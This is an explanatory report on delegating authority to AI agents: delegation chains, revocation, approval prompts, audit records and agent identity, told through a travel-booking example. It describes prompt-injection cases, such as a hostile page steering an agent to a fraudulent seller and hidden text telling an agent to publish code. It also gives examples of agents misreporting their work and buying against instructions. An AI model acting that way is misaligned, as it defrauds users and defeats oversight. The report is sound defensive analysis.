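### When one agent passes work to another

Maya's travel agent may hand the booking to a specialised agent, which may hand the payment to a third. No agent should be able to pass on authority that it doesn't have. At the end of a chain, the last agent's authority A should therefore be the intersection of all the grants along it:

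A = G₁ ∩ G₂ ∩ … ∩ Gₙ

An action is allowed only if every grant allows it. Suppose the three grants are as follows:

| Grant | What it allows | Authority of the agent that receives it |
|---|---|---|
| Maya to travel agent | Pay up to $600 for a refundable flight to Lisbon; email the client | The same |
| Travel agent to booking agent | Pay up to $700 for any flight on Airline X or Y | Up to $600 for a refundable flight to Lisbon on X or Y |
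| Booking agent to payment agent | Pay up to $550 to Airline X, Y or Z, today only | Up to $550 for a refundable flight to Lisbon on X or Y, today only |

The travel agent's $700 limit has no effect because Maya allowed only $600. The booking agent cannot add Airline Z. The second grant does not pass on permission to email the client.

Under token exchange, the authorisation server has to calculate the intersection and limit each token's authority to it when issuing the token, because the payment service can't be relied on to do so. A token can list earlier agents in nested "act" fields, but Jones and colleagues require services to treat those entries as information only. The payment service decides from the token's main fields and the current agent. If the authorisation server had copied the $700 limit into the booking agent's token, the payment service would have accepted a $650 charge.

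The "act" field also records who took part in a chain, but not the limits each of them set. The draft *Delegation Chain for OAuth 2.0* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) would add a signed record of each step, giving the two agents, the time and, optionally, the limits. The authorisation server signs each record. The agent passing on the authority should sign too, so that a compromised server can't invent a step and the agent can't deny one. Each grant must be no broader than the one before it, so a server following the draft would reject the request for $700. The draft covers only chains in a single line and expires on 8 December 2026 unless renewed.

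Calculating an intersection is easy for prices but hard for most other terms. Lodderstedt and colleagues warn that there is no standard way to compare two detailed requests, because each service decides what its fields mean. For example, permission to write includes permission to read in some systems but may not in others. Suppose Maya's grant requires a "refundable" fare and the booking agent's requires a "flexible" one, which may allow a change of date but no refund. Software cannot tell whether the second requirement is narrower unless somebody has defined both words.

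Intersecting permissions also doesn't limit what several agents do in total. Zhou and Zhang describe an agent with permission to buy one item that delegates to two purchasing agents, each of which may buy one. Both stay within their permissions, but the user gets two items. The remedy is a shared record in which an agent reserves a purchase before making it. Checking what remains and reserving it must be a single step, or two agents could both reserve the last permitted purchase.

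Repeated attempts can cause the same problem. If the airline's website times out, the first purchase may still have gone through. Shops can detect a duplicate if the second attempt carries the same identifier as the first. But if the agent responds to the timeout by choosing another website or fare, the second order looks new.

### From a plain request to enforceable rules

Maya asks for a flight in ordinary words, and something has to turn her words into the fields that a server can check. South and colleagues propose a complete scheme, which they call authenticated delegation. A receiving service should be able to verify that it is dealing with an AI agent, which person the agent acts for, and what that person has allowed. The scheme uses three tokens:

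- The user's ID token identifies Maya, as it does when she signs in to a website today.
- The agent-ID token identifies the agent and can describe its abilities and limitations.
- The delegation token, which Maya signs, refers to the other two and sets out the limits, the expiry time and where to check whether she has revoked it.

South and colleagues illustrate the value of an agent-ID token with an agent that gives diagnostic recommendations to a doctor. The agent logs in to a patient portal with credentials that do not show it can process only text. It therefore misses a specialist's video assessment and makes a recommendation from the written notes. With an agent-ID token, the portal could have requested human review.

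In their method, the user first sets limits in plain language, for example that the agent can read and change the folders for one project but not any financial folders. A language model turns this into a formal policy that lists the folders. The user corrects and approves the policy, and conventional software enforces it. The model's later behaviour then matters less, because even a hijacked agent cannot open a folder that the policy excludes.

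South and colleagues distinguish limits on resources, such as folders, accounts and websites, from limits on tasks, such as "draft a financial report". They recommend enforcing resource limits strictly and treating task limits as guidance, because software can list resources but cannot easily list everything a task involves. For Maya, resource limits could confine the agent to one card and three airlines. Choosing the right week is part of the task, so a policy built mainly on resource limits could leave that choice to the model.

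The model translating Maya's instructions into a policy may misinterpret an ambiguous phrase, such as by giving the wrong date for "next Tuesday". Maya is supposed to catch this when she reviews the policy, but South and colleagues acknowledge that people miss subtle errors and that longer policies are harder to check. An attacker who gets text into the model's input could also obtain a broader policy than she asked for. Keeping the translation separate from the agent's ordinary browsing makes such an attack less likely.

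A correct policy can also become outdated. A rule that excludes only the old financial folders will not cover a budget folder that somebody later creates under a new name. Some rules depend on the receiving service to enforce them, so Maya's limit is only as reliable as that service. South and colleagues left tests of translation accuracy to future work, so they report no error rate for their proposal.

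The scheme also creates a privacy risk. Maya's agent would reach each service through the company that handles her sign-ins, and that company could build a detailed profile of what she does. South and colleagues suggest giving her a different pseudonym at each service, but this makes the system more complex.

### Withdrawing permission

Senarath lists several events that could trigger revocation, the withdrawal of a permission so that later actions under it fail. For example, the user might withdraw consent, or an administrator might disable the agent or the app. Revocation takes effect only once a service is informed of it. Some services check a token's signature and expiry time without contacting the server that issued it, so they could accept a revoked token until it expires.

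A chain of agents makes this worse. In token exchange, the new token isn't closely tied to the old one, and Jones and colleagues leave each system to decide whether revoking one affects the other. Suppose the travel agent exchanges its token at 9:50 for a one-hour token for the booking agent, and Maya revokes the travel agent's permission at 10:00. The booking agent might be able to keep buying until 10:50.

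Ibrahim and Li (2026), in *Overlaying Governance*, avoid relying on the contents of old tokens. Their system keeps a current map of relationships between people, agents and resources, and consults it whenever an agent asks for access. An agent may open a document only if all of these conditions hold at that moment:

- a person who may open the document is at the start of the chain;
- an unbroken chain of delegations leads from that person to the agent, and conditions such as time limits still hold;
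- the agent has an active session in the part of the organisation to which the document belongs.

If Maya removes her delegation to the travel agent, she also breaks the chain of delegation to the booking agent, whose next request fails. Ibrahim and Li proved that their rules never authorise an agent without such a chain. They call the approach compositional because it adds agent rules to an organisation's existing permissions without changing human access.

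One of their examples concerns prompt injection. A planning agent gives one agent permission to read a design document and another permission to change the project's code. The document contains a hidden instruction to publish the code. The reading agent may be deceived, but it can't publish the code because it has no permission to access it. The protection weakens if the reading agent passes the instruction to the coding agent, which does have that permission.

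The constant checking takes little time. Ibrahim and Li tested models of Google Drive and Slack with up to about 786,000 relationships. The median check took less than 7 milliseconds, even in the largest model. The average check took up to 2.2 times as long as in the same system without agents, because a few checks in large models were much slower. The data were synthetic, so a real organisation could see different times.

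The design assumes that all the agents can reach a central system and that every request passes through a checkpoint. A company can arrange that for its own documents and code. Maya's situation is harder because her mail provider, bank and airline are separate businesses with no shared record of her permissions.

When several people have authorised the same agent, one person's withdrawal may not end its access. VERA, a 2026 system that Zhou and Zhang describe, removes individual links in a chain of permissions and lets a shared agent keep its access while at least one independent route remains. If Maya and a colleague have both authorised an agent to read a project folder, it can still read the folder after Maya withdraws her permission. That protects the colleague's work, but Maya may believe she has ended the agent's access.

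Revocation also can't undo past actions. Zhou and Zhang point out that it can block future reading but can't recall information that somebody has already received. Once the agent has submitted an order, only the airline can stop it. If the order timed out, revoking the permission prevents another attempt but doesn't show whether the first succeeded. The software should keep counting that ticket against Maya's limit until the airline confirms whether the order went through.

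### Which grants would have stopped Failures A and B

Different grants would have affected the fraudulent payment in Failure A and the wrong-week ticket in Failure B as follows:

| Grant | Failure A | Failure B |
|---|---|---|
| Password or logged-in browser | Goes through | Goes through |
| Token for payments up to $600 | Goes through | Goes through |
| The same token, naming the agent | Goes through | Goes through |
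| Payment only to an airline Maya has named | Stopped | Goes through |
| Refundable fares only | Goes through if the seller calls the fare refundable | Stopped if the airline reports fare conditions |
| Travel dates that Maya enters herself | Goes through if the seller offers those dates | Stopped if software compares the dates |

Maya can't name an airline before the agent has found one, but Zhou and Zhang suggest authorising work in stages. The agent could first search without the power to pay, then request permission for one purchase, with the seller and price filled in. Signed payment mandates can carry these details to the shop and the bank. The hostile page could still influence the search, so the agent might propose the fraudulent seller. Asking for permission would then protect Maya only if she recognised that the seller was fake or a check against a reliable directory of airlines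 revealed it.

In Failure B, if the agent filled in the date limit, its misreading would carry over to every later agent in the chain, and narrowing the authority at each step couldn't restore the date Maya meant. A refundability rule, however, doesn't depend on the agent understanding the date. The agent might still book the wrong week, but Maya could cancel the ticket and recover her $540 under the fare's conditions.

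## What approving each action does and does not secure

Maya might catch the wrong week in Failure B if the agent had to ask before paying. An approval step gives the decision to Maya, who knows which week she meant, but it protects her only if the request shows the date and she reads it.

### When the user decides

A provider can ask for approval at different moments, and the moment determines what the user can see.

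| Arrangement | What Maya sees | When she decides |
|---|---|---|
| Approve every action | The goods and price of this purchase | Just before payment |
| Approve above a threshold | The same, but only for actions that a rule treats as risky | Just before those actions |
| Approve the instruction once | Her own request and limits, such as $600 for a flight | Before the agent has found a seller |
| Delay with a chance to cancel | A notice of what the agent is about to do or has just done | During a countdown; if she does nothing, the action stands |

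OpenAI requires a security check for every purchase through ChatGPT Wallet. The agent has already chosen the seller by the time Maya sees the items, the total and the card. Her fingerprint or face scan is good evidence that she, rather than someone who had picked up her phone, approved the purchase, but not that she read the screen. She won't learn that a ticket is non-refundable unless the item description includes the fare conditions.

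Other products ask only about riskier actions. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that Operator, an earlier OpenAI agent that used a web browser, asked for confirmation before actions with real-world consequences. Operator also required the user to watch while it worked on sensitive sites such as email, and it declined some high-risk tasks. Amazon's Bedrock Agents can ask a person for a yes or no, or hand the proposed action back so that the person can change its details. If Maya's agent handed the booking back, she could correct the date without restarting the search.

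Price is the easiest threshold to apply, but it is a poor measure of risk. With a $100 threshold, the software would ask the user to approve the $540 ticket but not the email in Failure C, which costs nothing to send and promises a 10% discount. Ten purchases of $90 would also go through without approval unless the software kept a running total.

Delaying an action interrupts the user less than asking for approval. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, suggests but does not test a short countdown for reversible actions, which the user could cancel before they run or undo afterwards. This suits email well, because a message that the mail system is still holding has not reached anyone. It is a poor fit for a non-refundable ticket once the airline has issued it. A countdown also treats silence as consent, so it does not protect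 Maya if she is asleep.

### The case for asking less often

In June 2026 Visa announced that it had built its payment network into ChatGPT. In *Visa thinks it's a great idea for AI agents to shop*, Ortutay and Sweet (2026) report an example from Jack Forestell, Visa's chief product and strategy officer, in which a customer asks for wireless headphones under $150 and the chatbot finds and buys a pair. Visa plans to protect customers with spending limits, approved merchants and some required approvals. It expects most customers to approve each purchase at first. Forestell imagines an agent asking, "Do you want me to just not check?" after a customer has approved a thousand purchases.

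A thousand approvals are evidence that the agent chooses well only if the customer was reading the requests, since someone who approved everything out of habit would have the same history. Forestell's argument is more convincing for small, repetitive purchases. Axios' *Visa plugs OpenAI into payments infrastructure* (2026) gives the example of a coding agent that buys extra computing services within limits its user has set. The user would probably have little to add to each decision.

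Shlomit Wagman (2026), a fellow at Harvard Kennedy School and founder of Integria AI, argues that per-purchase approval "will not last, and it shouldn't", because an agent that needs it is only a faster checkout button. In *Your AI agent has a wallet. Who answers for its decisions?*, Wagman imagines an agent booking a family holiday on a $5,000 budget. It books non-refundable flights for the wrong weekend and a hotel 40 minutes from the beach, then accepts an offer from the airline's agent that quietly removes the checked bags. Every payment was authorised, and every merchant delivered what the agent ordered.

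The example is a stronger argument against relying on a budget than against approval. A parent who had to approve the flights could have noticed the wrong weekend, if the screen showed the dates, though perhaps not the missing bags. Wagman's alternative also keeps some approvals. The user's instruction would list priorities, acceptable trade-offs and when the agent must ask, such as "nothing nonrefundable without asking me". In Failure B, that condition would have made the agent ask, as long as the software applying it had the fare's terms.

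### How often people catch a bad action

The largest body of data comes from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which used to ask by default before it ran commands or changed files. Users approved 97% of these prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most of the commands were probably safe, so the approval rate alone does not show that users were careless. Anthropic therefore commissioned an experiment in which the right answer to each prompt was known.

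A research vendor had 1,053 paid professional testers work on coding tasks in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. About 17% refused when the command appeared early in a session, compared with about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts.

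Fatigue is a likely reason for the decline, although testers who clicked quickly may also have reached more prompts. The testers were not protecting their own code, so they may have taken less care than they would at work. The experiment measured the decline within one session, not over months of use. Evidence about longer experience is indirect. 62% of Claude Code users had at some point switched off permission checks or told the software to stop asking about shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer.

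Anthropic compared the testers with auto mode, in which a second AI system reviews each action and blocks those it judges dangerous. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%. The testers caught only six that it missed, so requiring both checks would have raised the total to 943. Anthropic used these results to justify making auto mode the default. The test covered commands whose danger was visible in the text, and an automatic reviewer has a harder task when an agent tries to buy Maya an ordinary airline ticket for the wrong week.

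Yan studied decisions closer to hers. In a simulated day of email, travel and shopping, 113 people who did not work in software supervised an agent that took 18 actions. Eleven were necessary for the day's tasks, and seven went beyond them. One group of 34 had to approve or deny every action, described in plain language with the data, recipient or amount involved. They approved 40% of the actions that went beyond the tasks:

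| Action nobody had asked for | Share who approved it |
|---|---|
| Call the airport to confirm the flight | 88% |
| Add $12 travel insurance | 35% |
| Permanently delete an old work timesheet | 35% |
| Buy a $25 airport lounge pass | 32% |
| Post publicly that the user is travelling | 21% |

Some of these approvals may have been sensible, since a traveller may be glad of a call to the airport without having asked for it. The participants also risked no money of their own. Still, about a third of them let the agent buy something outside the task, and together they refused about 6% of the actions the tasks needed.

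Yan's participants blocked a larger share of unwanted actions than Anthropic's testers did. Plain wording may have helped, but the studies differ in too many other ways to tell. Fewer prompts did not produce better decisions in Yan's study. A second group saw only ten of the 18 actions because a model had already allowed the other eight. This group approved 46% of the unrequested actions.

The study also tested approval in advance by having another 35 participants write standing rules for spending, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private information, with a choice of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, so they still had to make most decisions when the agent was about to act, and they then approved 67% of the unrequested actions they saw. This group blocked about 20 percentage points less of the agent's overreach than the group that was asked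 to approve every action. Because the two designs were compared as a whole, the difference cannot be attributed to writing rules making people more permissive. The results do show that a rule sets a firm limit only when the user decides in advance instead of choosing "ask".

### What the prompt shows and who writes it

People can't refuse a consequence that the approval prompt leaves out. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging users' files. In 80 of them, the user had let actions run without prompts, and in 31 the prompt showed a command but not its effect. One such command, "python3 setup.py", looks routine but runs whatever code the script contains. A prompt asking Maya to let the agent click "Confirm" on an airline's website wouldn't show her what the click would do either.

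To approve a purchase, Maya needs to know who receives the money, how much, what she gets and on what terms, and whether she can reverse the purchase. To approve an email, she needs the recipient's address and the full text. If the agent summarises the email in Failure C as "Tell the client you arrive on Tuesday", the summary is accurate but omits the promised discount, so Maya would approve the discount without having seen it.

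An agent's account of its own work can also be false. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) watched 12 employees of a large technology company use a browser-based agent. One participant asked it to add garlic puffs and fries to a pizza order. According to the agent's log, the cart held three items, and the participant believed this, but the cart held only two.

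A hijacked agent makes the problem worse, because the attacker may influence both the action and the description of it. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, Google DeepMind researchers expect attacks that wear reviewers down with prompts or show them harmless-looking summaries. Conventional software can reduce this risk by building the approval prompt directly from the tool call and the seller's checkout data. That would expose the discount in Failure C but help less in Failure A, where the fraudulent seller supplies the checkout data.

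Better presentation also has limits. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues designed an interface that showed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, and tested it with another 12 people. Participants found errors faster, by about 0.65 standard deviations, but their accuracy hardly changed, and when they missed an error they were more confident that the agent was right. Those who accepted wrong answers often said that the agent had followed a reasonable process. These estimates are rough because there were so few participants, but they are a reason not to judge a prompt by how reassuring people find it.

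### Failure B with a poor prompt and a good one

Suppose Maya is due in Lisbon on Tuesday 12 January, but her agent has chosen a flight that arrives on Tuesday 19 January. A poor prompt might read, "Book your Lisbon flight, arriving Tuesday? $540, within your $600 limit." This is all true, but it leaves out the date. The day matches the one she mentioned and the price is acceptable, so nothing suggests that she should look further before using her fingerprint to authorise the wrong ticket.

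A good prompt would set her request beside the ticket:

| | What Maya asked for | What the agent will buy |
|---|---|---|
| Arrival | Tuesday; calendar entry for Lisbon on 12 January | Tuesday **19 January** |
| Refund | Refundable | **Non-refundable** |
| Price | At most $600 | $540, paid to Airline X |
| If she changes her mind | A refund | The airline keeps the $540 |

The two columns need separate sources. The left one should come from Maya's own words and her calendar, and the right one from the airline's checkout page. If the model that misread her request fills in both, it may write 19 January twice, and the columns will match even though the date is wrong.

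Software that can read the fare's terms could reject the non-refundable ticket and keep searching, which would save Maya a prompt. It is more useful to ask her to check the date, because her calendar might be empty or she might have moved the meeting by phone that morning, and then only she could supply the right date. Showing the full date gives her a chance to notice the mistake, though no study has measured how many people in her position would.

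### Does approval only move the blame?

Critics say approval prompts protect the provider more than the user. Maya delegated the booking to save time, yet she must now check the agent's work while doing her own. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) describes how users judge whether each step is accurate, safe and appropriate while pursuing their own goals, and how repeated prompts wear down their attention. If Maya approves the wrong ticket, the provider can point to the record of her fingerprint approval, which may matter in a later dispute over who bears the loss.

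The studies give this objection considerable support. In Yan's experiment, a human had approved 133 of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead under the standing rules. Participants in every group reported high control, even those whose rules protected them least. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), which began with a study of 12 people's everyday use of AI, likewise found that users were often unaware of lapses in their own oversight. An approval is therefore weak evidence that the user understood the action, especially if the user had already approved dozens of others that day.

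Approval can still catch serious mistakes, and people do not accept everything an agent proposes. Claude Code users rejected 39% of the plans it presented, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. It is easier to see how a plan relates to a goal than how a single command does, although some users may have rejected plans because their preferences had changed rather than because they had found an error. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to working systems, even with auto mode available.

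The group that saw ten prompts in Yan's study shows that asking rarely is not enough. The prompt also has to show a specific fact to someone who can judge it. For Maya's trip, that favours letting the agent search freely, having software reject fares that break her stated terms, and asking her once, before payment, to confirm the full date and the seller. She could still miss the mistake, which would cost her $540, but reading the date takes only a few seconds.

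## Records that show who did what

In Failure B, if Maya's agent buys the wrong-week ticket through a browser where she has already logged in, the airline logs a $540 purchase by Maya, as it would if she had bought the ticket herself. Neither she nor the airline can use that entry to establish whether a person or an agent chose the date.

In *Know Your Agent*, Loosemore (2026) warns public services and businesses that some agents will identify themselves, while others will work inside the customer's session and may be indistinguishable from the customer. He recommends checking and recording the evidence that agents present when they identify themselves. For consequential actions, he also recommends spending caps, a fresh confirmation, a receipt and a way to undo the action, all of which work without such evidence. A receipt showing the full date could alert Maya to the mistake even if the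 airline never learned that an agent was involved.

### What a useful record contains

An access token with an "act" field can name the agent, but a dispute needs more detail. Besanson (2026), in *SARC*, proposes a design for controlling agents as they run, in which every log entry carries six items called an attribution tuple:

α = ⟨P, planner, executor, tool, auth, C_eval⟩

To fill it in for Failure A, suppose Maya's travel agent reads the hostile page, decides to pay, and passes the payment to a separate payment agent.

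| Item | What it records | Entry for the $580 payment |
|---|---|---|
| P | Who asked, and the agents that passed the work on | Maya → travel agent → payment agent |
| planner | The agent that chose the action | Travel agent |
| executor | The agent that issued the tool call | Payment agent |
| tool | The tool it called | Card payment |
| auth | The authority left after combining every grant in the chain | Pay up to $600 for a refundable flight to Lisbon |
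| C_eval | The limits that software checked, with the results | Credential valid: passed. Price at most $600: passed |

An investigator can see from the last row that the software checked the credential and the price but not the seller. The payment went through because a rule was missing. Besanson acknowledges that if the rules omit a kind of harm, the system produces good records of compliance with the wrong rules.

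The tuple leaves out the seller's name and the amount, so the log must store the tool call alongside the tuple. The tuple also omits the reason for choosing that seller. Besanson's design separately labels imported text with its source, which could help trace the seller's name to an unfamiliar web page.

Besanson says that the tuple prevents anyone from attributing an action to a person who did not authorise the chain. Maya did authorise this chain, so her name correctly comes first, but that does not settle whether the law treats the payment as hers. The design's main test compared how well different systems enforced limits in a simulated purchasing task. It did not test whether people could use the records to resolve real disputes.

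### Identifying one agent among thousands

An AI travel agent could have thousands of users, so the product's name alone wouldn't show whose agent took an action. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) proposed an ID for each instance, which is roughly one user's conversation with an AI system. The paper compares this ID to an aircraft's tail number, which can be used to look up that plane's history. The ID would combine a unique string with information such as the company running the system, earlier incidents, and any instances that created this one or that it created. *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) had already suggested that identifiers could link an action to an agent and its user, developer and deployer.

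Before the airline relies on an ID, it needs to know four things:

- nobody altered the ID on its way to the airline;
- the claimed issuer really issued it;
- it belongs to the instance making the request;
- the issuer is trustworthy.

Encryption and digital signatures can establish the first two. The third requires a reliable link between the ID and what the instance sends, because otherwise an attacker could attach a genuine ID to another agent. No signature can establish the fourth. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) adds that attackers could steal IDs or use them to target particular agents and their users.

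Chan and colleagues recommended limited experiments with agent IDs, especially for agents that make payments or contact people, and wanted services to remain open to agents without them. According to a November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025*, it was still too early to tell whether ID schemes would work at scale. *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* (Flanagan, 2026) reports that a year later, engineers at an IETF meeting were still discussing how identifying a piece of software differs from identifying one running copy of it.

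### Signed web requests

Web Bot Auth is a draft standard that lets an agent identify itself to a website without arranging anything in advance:

1. The agent's provider creates a private key, which it keeps secret, and a matching public key, which it publishes at a web address it controls.
2. The agent signs a request with the private key. It includes the signature, an expiry time and the address of the public key.
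3. The website fetches the public key and checks the signature. It can reuse the key for later requests.

*HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026) states that a valid signature shows that someone holding a key published at that address signed the covered parts of the request. The signature does not show who operates the agent, whether the agent is harmless or whether anyone authorised the request. The airline could therefore recognise the service behind Maya's agent, but it would not learn that Maya was the user or that she wanted a refundable fare. The charter in the IETF's *Web Bot Auth (webbotauth)* excludes authenticating the user.

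The signature may also cover only the website's name and the address of the key. Anyone who captures such a signature can attach it to a different request to the same site until it expires. The draft recommends an expiry time of no more than 24 hours. The internet company Cloudflare suggests about a minute, according to *Explaining Web Bot Auth* (Rijo, 2026). Order details usually travel in the body of a request, which the signature covers only if the agent adds a digest of the body. Without that digest, a log of valid signatures doesn't prove what the agent ordered.

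If somebody steals the private key, the provider can remove the public key from its site, but websites may continue to accept the stolen key until they refresh their stored copies of the public key.

Cloudflare proposed the method in May 2025, and an IETF working group adopted the draft in September 2026, five months after it had planned to submit a finished specification for approval. OpenAI's ChatGPT agent and Amazon's service for running agents already sign their requests. Google's *Authenticate requests with Web Bot Auth (experimental)* says that Google signs only some requests and advises websites to keep checking network addresses. *Meta's Muse agent gains a signed ID in a quiet test* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Meta began signing some of Muse's requests around 12 October, but that few carried a signature by the end of that month. An unsigned request that appears to come from Muse could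 therefore be genuine.

Many users can share one signed agent. Cloudflare offers websites a "Hashed User ID" that lets them block one abusive account without blocking everyone else who uses the same agent (Rijo, 2026, *Websites pay for nearly all 14 AI agent problems, Cloudflare argues*). The ID distinguishes Maya from other users but does not tell the airline what she authorised.

### Credentials from an issuer

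A verifiable credential is a signed statement that an agent can carry from one service to another. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues, 2026) describes three roles. An issuer, such as an auditor, signs a statement about the agent. The agent holds the credential and presents it. A verifier, such as an airline, checks the issuer's signature and asks the agent to prove that it controls the matching private key. The agent can use a decentralised identifier derived from its public key, so no central registry has to assign one.

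The airline still has to trust the issuer, and a statement that was true when it was signed may no longer be. Ramil and colleagues point out that under earlier schemes an operator could obtain valid credentials and then secretly replace the model. Their design adds a fingerprint of the model, checks on its behaviour, and a time-limited delegation from a responsible person. The fingerprint would not reveal the hijacking in Failure A, because the planted text changes what the model does without changing the model itself. The behaviour checks might reveal it if a single fraudulent purchase looked unusual enough.

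| Method | What a valid check establishes | Whom the airline must trust | Adoption in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instance ID | Which conversation or run the action came from | The issuer of the ID | Proposals, with no common standard |
| Web Bot Auth | That someone with a published key signed the request | The owner of the web address, and any company that checks signatures for the airline | Draft standard; several large companies sign at least some requests |
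| Verifiable credential | That an issuer made a statement about the holder of a key | The issuer | Research designs for identifying agents |

### When each company has part of the record

Accurate records don't always resolve a dispute. In *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money*, Luitel (2026) imagines a user who asks an agent to find a shirt for less than $30 but not to buy it. The agent buys one anyway. The retailer has an order from the user's account, the agent's provider has the instruction not to buy, and the payment service has the charge, but nothing in these records connects the charge to the instruction.

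In Luitel's solution, the provider converts the user's request into specific limits for the user to approve. It then signs a record that links the user's account, the agent, the task and those limits. The retailer checks the signed limits before accepting payment, so it would refuse to sell the shirt. Every request also carries a random task reference, which each company stores. This reference only connects the records and does not give the agent permission to do anything.

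In Failure B, the signed limits might contain the wrong week, but the provider would also have Maya's original words. An investigator could compare the two and find where the date changed.

Parts of this arrangement exist for payments, where Google's Agent Payments Protocol creates records of the limits the user approved. The AI AGENT Act, a bill in the US Senate, would generally require agents acting for users to keep records, but would not expressly require a linked chain of records across companies. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology proposes to start with agents inside organisations and may later cover agents from untrusted outside sources, such as Maya's agent when it contacts an airline.

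*An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kühlewind and Birkholz, 2026) describes a user who asks for a cheap flight and ends up with a non-cancellable business-class ticket. The request passed through the user's agent, a booking agency's agent and an airline's agent, and the user cannot tell which one made the mistake. In the proposed design, each participant records its own part and passes shared identifiers along with the work, so that an auditor can reconstruct the sequence.

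This is an early proposal. *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)* (Kühlewind, 2026) asked the IETF in May 2026 to hold a session on the subject. The IETF declined in July but held a session in November, with half an hour on the agenda to discuss what a working group should cover.

### When agents summarise each other's work

A company's own logs can also omit the details needed to trace an error. Suppose the travel agent tells a booking agent which flight to find, and the booking agent buys a ticket for the wrong week. If the only entry in the travel agent's log is "Booking agent bought a flight to Lisbon for $540", an investigator can't tell which agent made the error. The travel agent may have sent the wrong date, 19 January, or it may have sent the right one, 12 January, and the booking agent changed it.

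Besanson uses the term "attribution dilution" for a related problem. After several handovers, the log still identifies who took each action but obscures how that action connects to the original request. Besanson proposes storing the log as a tree, in which each agent's entries sit under the request that started its work and no agent may replace them with a summary. The links between parent and child instances that Chan and colleagues propose would help reconstruct the same tree. But when another company runs the booking agent, Maya's provider can keep the full tree only if that company shares its entries.

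### Making changes detectable

The company that stores a record may also be the company that the record would embarrass. A tamper-evident log makes later changes detectable. One common method uses a hash, a short code computed from data in such a way that any change to the data almost certainly produces a different code. Each entry's hash also includes the previous one:

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁ ‖ rᵢ)

Here rᵢ is the new entry, H is the hash function and ‖ joins the two pieces of data. If the provider edits an old entry, its hash and every later hash change. The provider could recalculate them all, so an outsider needs to keep a copy of a recent hash for comparison.

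Kühlewind and Birkholz propose keeping the log separate from the agent, because an agent that records itself cannot prove to a third party that its record is genuine. An independent transparency log could issue a receipt for each record, which would make it hard for the provider to deny later that the record existed. But these methods protect a record only once it is written. If a hijacked agent writes that Maya approved the fraudulent seller, the log preserves that false statement. Conventional software should therefore record the tool calls and approvals directly.

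Hashes can also connect an approval to a transaction. *Provable Authority*, by Blackburn, Hines and colleagues (2026), describes a system from their company, ChainIT, that hashes details such as the payer, payee and amount. The user approves that exact hash, so changing the payee after approval would produce a different one. In Failure B, a hash of only the payment details would still match, because Maya approved $540 to the right airline. The hash would have to include the date to reveal a change of date after approval, and even then it wouldn't show whether Maya had noticed the wrong date.

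### Working out why the agent did it

Even a complete, unaltered log may not show why an agent acted. The attribution tuple for the email in Failure C would be the same whatever led the agent to promise the discount. To distinguish the possible causes, an investigator needs the conversation and the material the agent read.

| Possible cause of the 10% discount | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
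| Hijacking | The client's email contained hidden text telling the agent to offer a discount |
| Misreading | The agent had opened an old message in which Maya considered a discount for someone else |
| Poor instructions | Maya wrote, "Offer whatever you need to, as long as he keeps Tuesday free" |
| The model's own choice | Neither Maya's messages nor anything the agent read mentioned a discount |

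The provider has to save web pages and emails as the agent received them. A fraudulent seller can remove planted text after the payment or show it only to agents, so someone who visits the page later may not see it.

Finding hostile text does not prove that it caused the action. To test whether it did, an investigator could rerun the task many times, with and without the text. If the agent often promised a discount with the text and never did without it, hijacking would be the likely explanation. This test needs the same model, instructions and tool results, and the provider may have since replaced the model. Asking the agent for its reasons is less reliable, since agents can give false accounts of their own work.

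Some disputes would remain even with all this evidence. If Maya wrote only "next Tuesday", the record would show her exact words, but people could still disagree about whether she had been unclear or the agent had misread her.

### The privacy cost

The same evidence can reveal a lot about the user. Flanagan contrasts a record of visits to airline websites with an instruction to find a cheap flight that accommodates a medical condition and gets the user to a job interview without their employer finding out. The instruction reveals the user's purpose, health and budget, and which decisions they were willing to delegate. Maya's records would also contain her client's emails, although the client never agreed to let her agent's provider store them.

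Identifiers also create a privacy risk. If Maya's agent presents the same ID to an airline, a pharmacy and a recruitment site, the three companies could combine their records of her. Flanagan points out that a service can often verify an agent's authority without knowing who granted it. Luitel suggests giving each task a new random reference that expires quickly and is visible only to the companies involved. Chan and colleagues would show different parts of an ID to different parties, for example by letting only government authorities see the user's identity. They caution that recipients could pass the information on, and that a data breach or legal investigation could expose it.

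A provider could also keep the conversation encrypted and give other companies only its hash. In a dispute, it would disclose the relevant messages, and the others could check them against the hash. The provider should add random data before hashing, because otherwise someone could guess a short message and check the guess against the hash. The provider would still have the full text.

Deleting the text sooner would protect Maya better but could leave her without evidence. Suppose her provider deletes conversations and saved pages after 30 days, and the client first asks for the 10% discount three months later. The email would still be in both mailboxes, but nobody could check what had led the agent to write it.

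## Payment mandates and card-network rules for agents

When Maya buys a flight on an airline's website, her click on "buy" shows that she is present, has seen the price and agrees to pay it. Google designed the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) for purchases without this click. Today's payment systems assume that a human clicks "buy" on a trusted website, according to AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation*. An agent may search in the morning, choose a fare at noon and pay at midnight. PYMNTS's *Visa Maps a Path to Agentic Commerce That Feels Familiar* describes an agent's purchase as a process rather than a moment. Shops have also spent years learning to block automated buyers, and Visa reports that the shops' systems often flag legitimate agents as threats.

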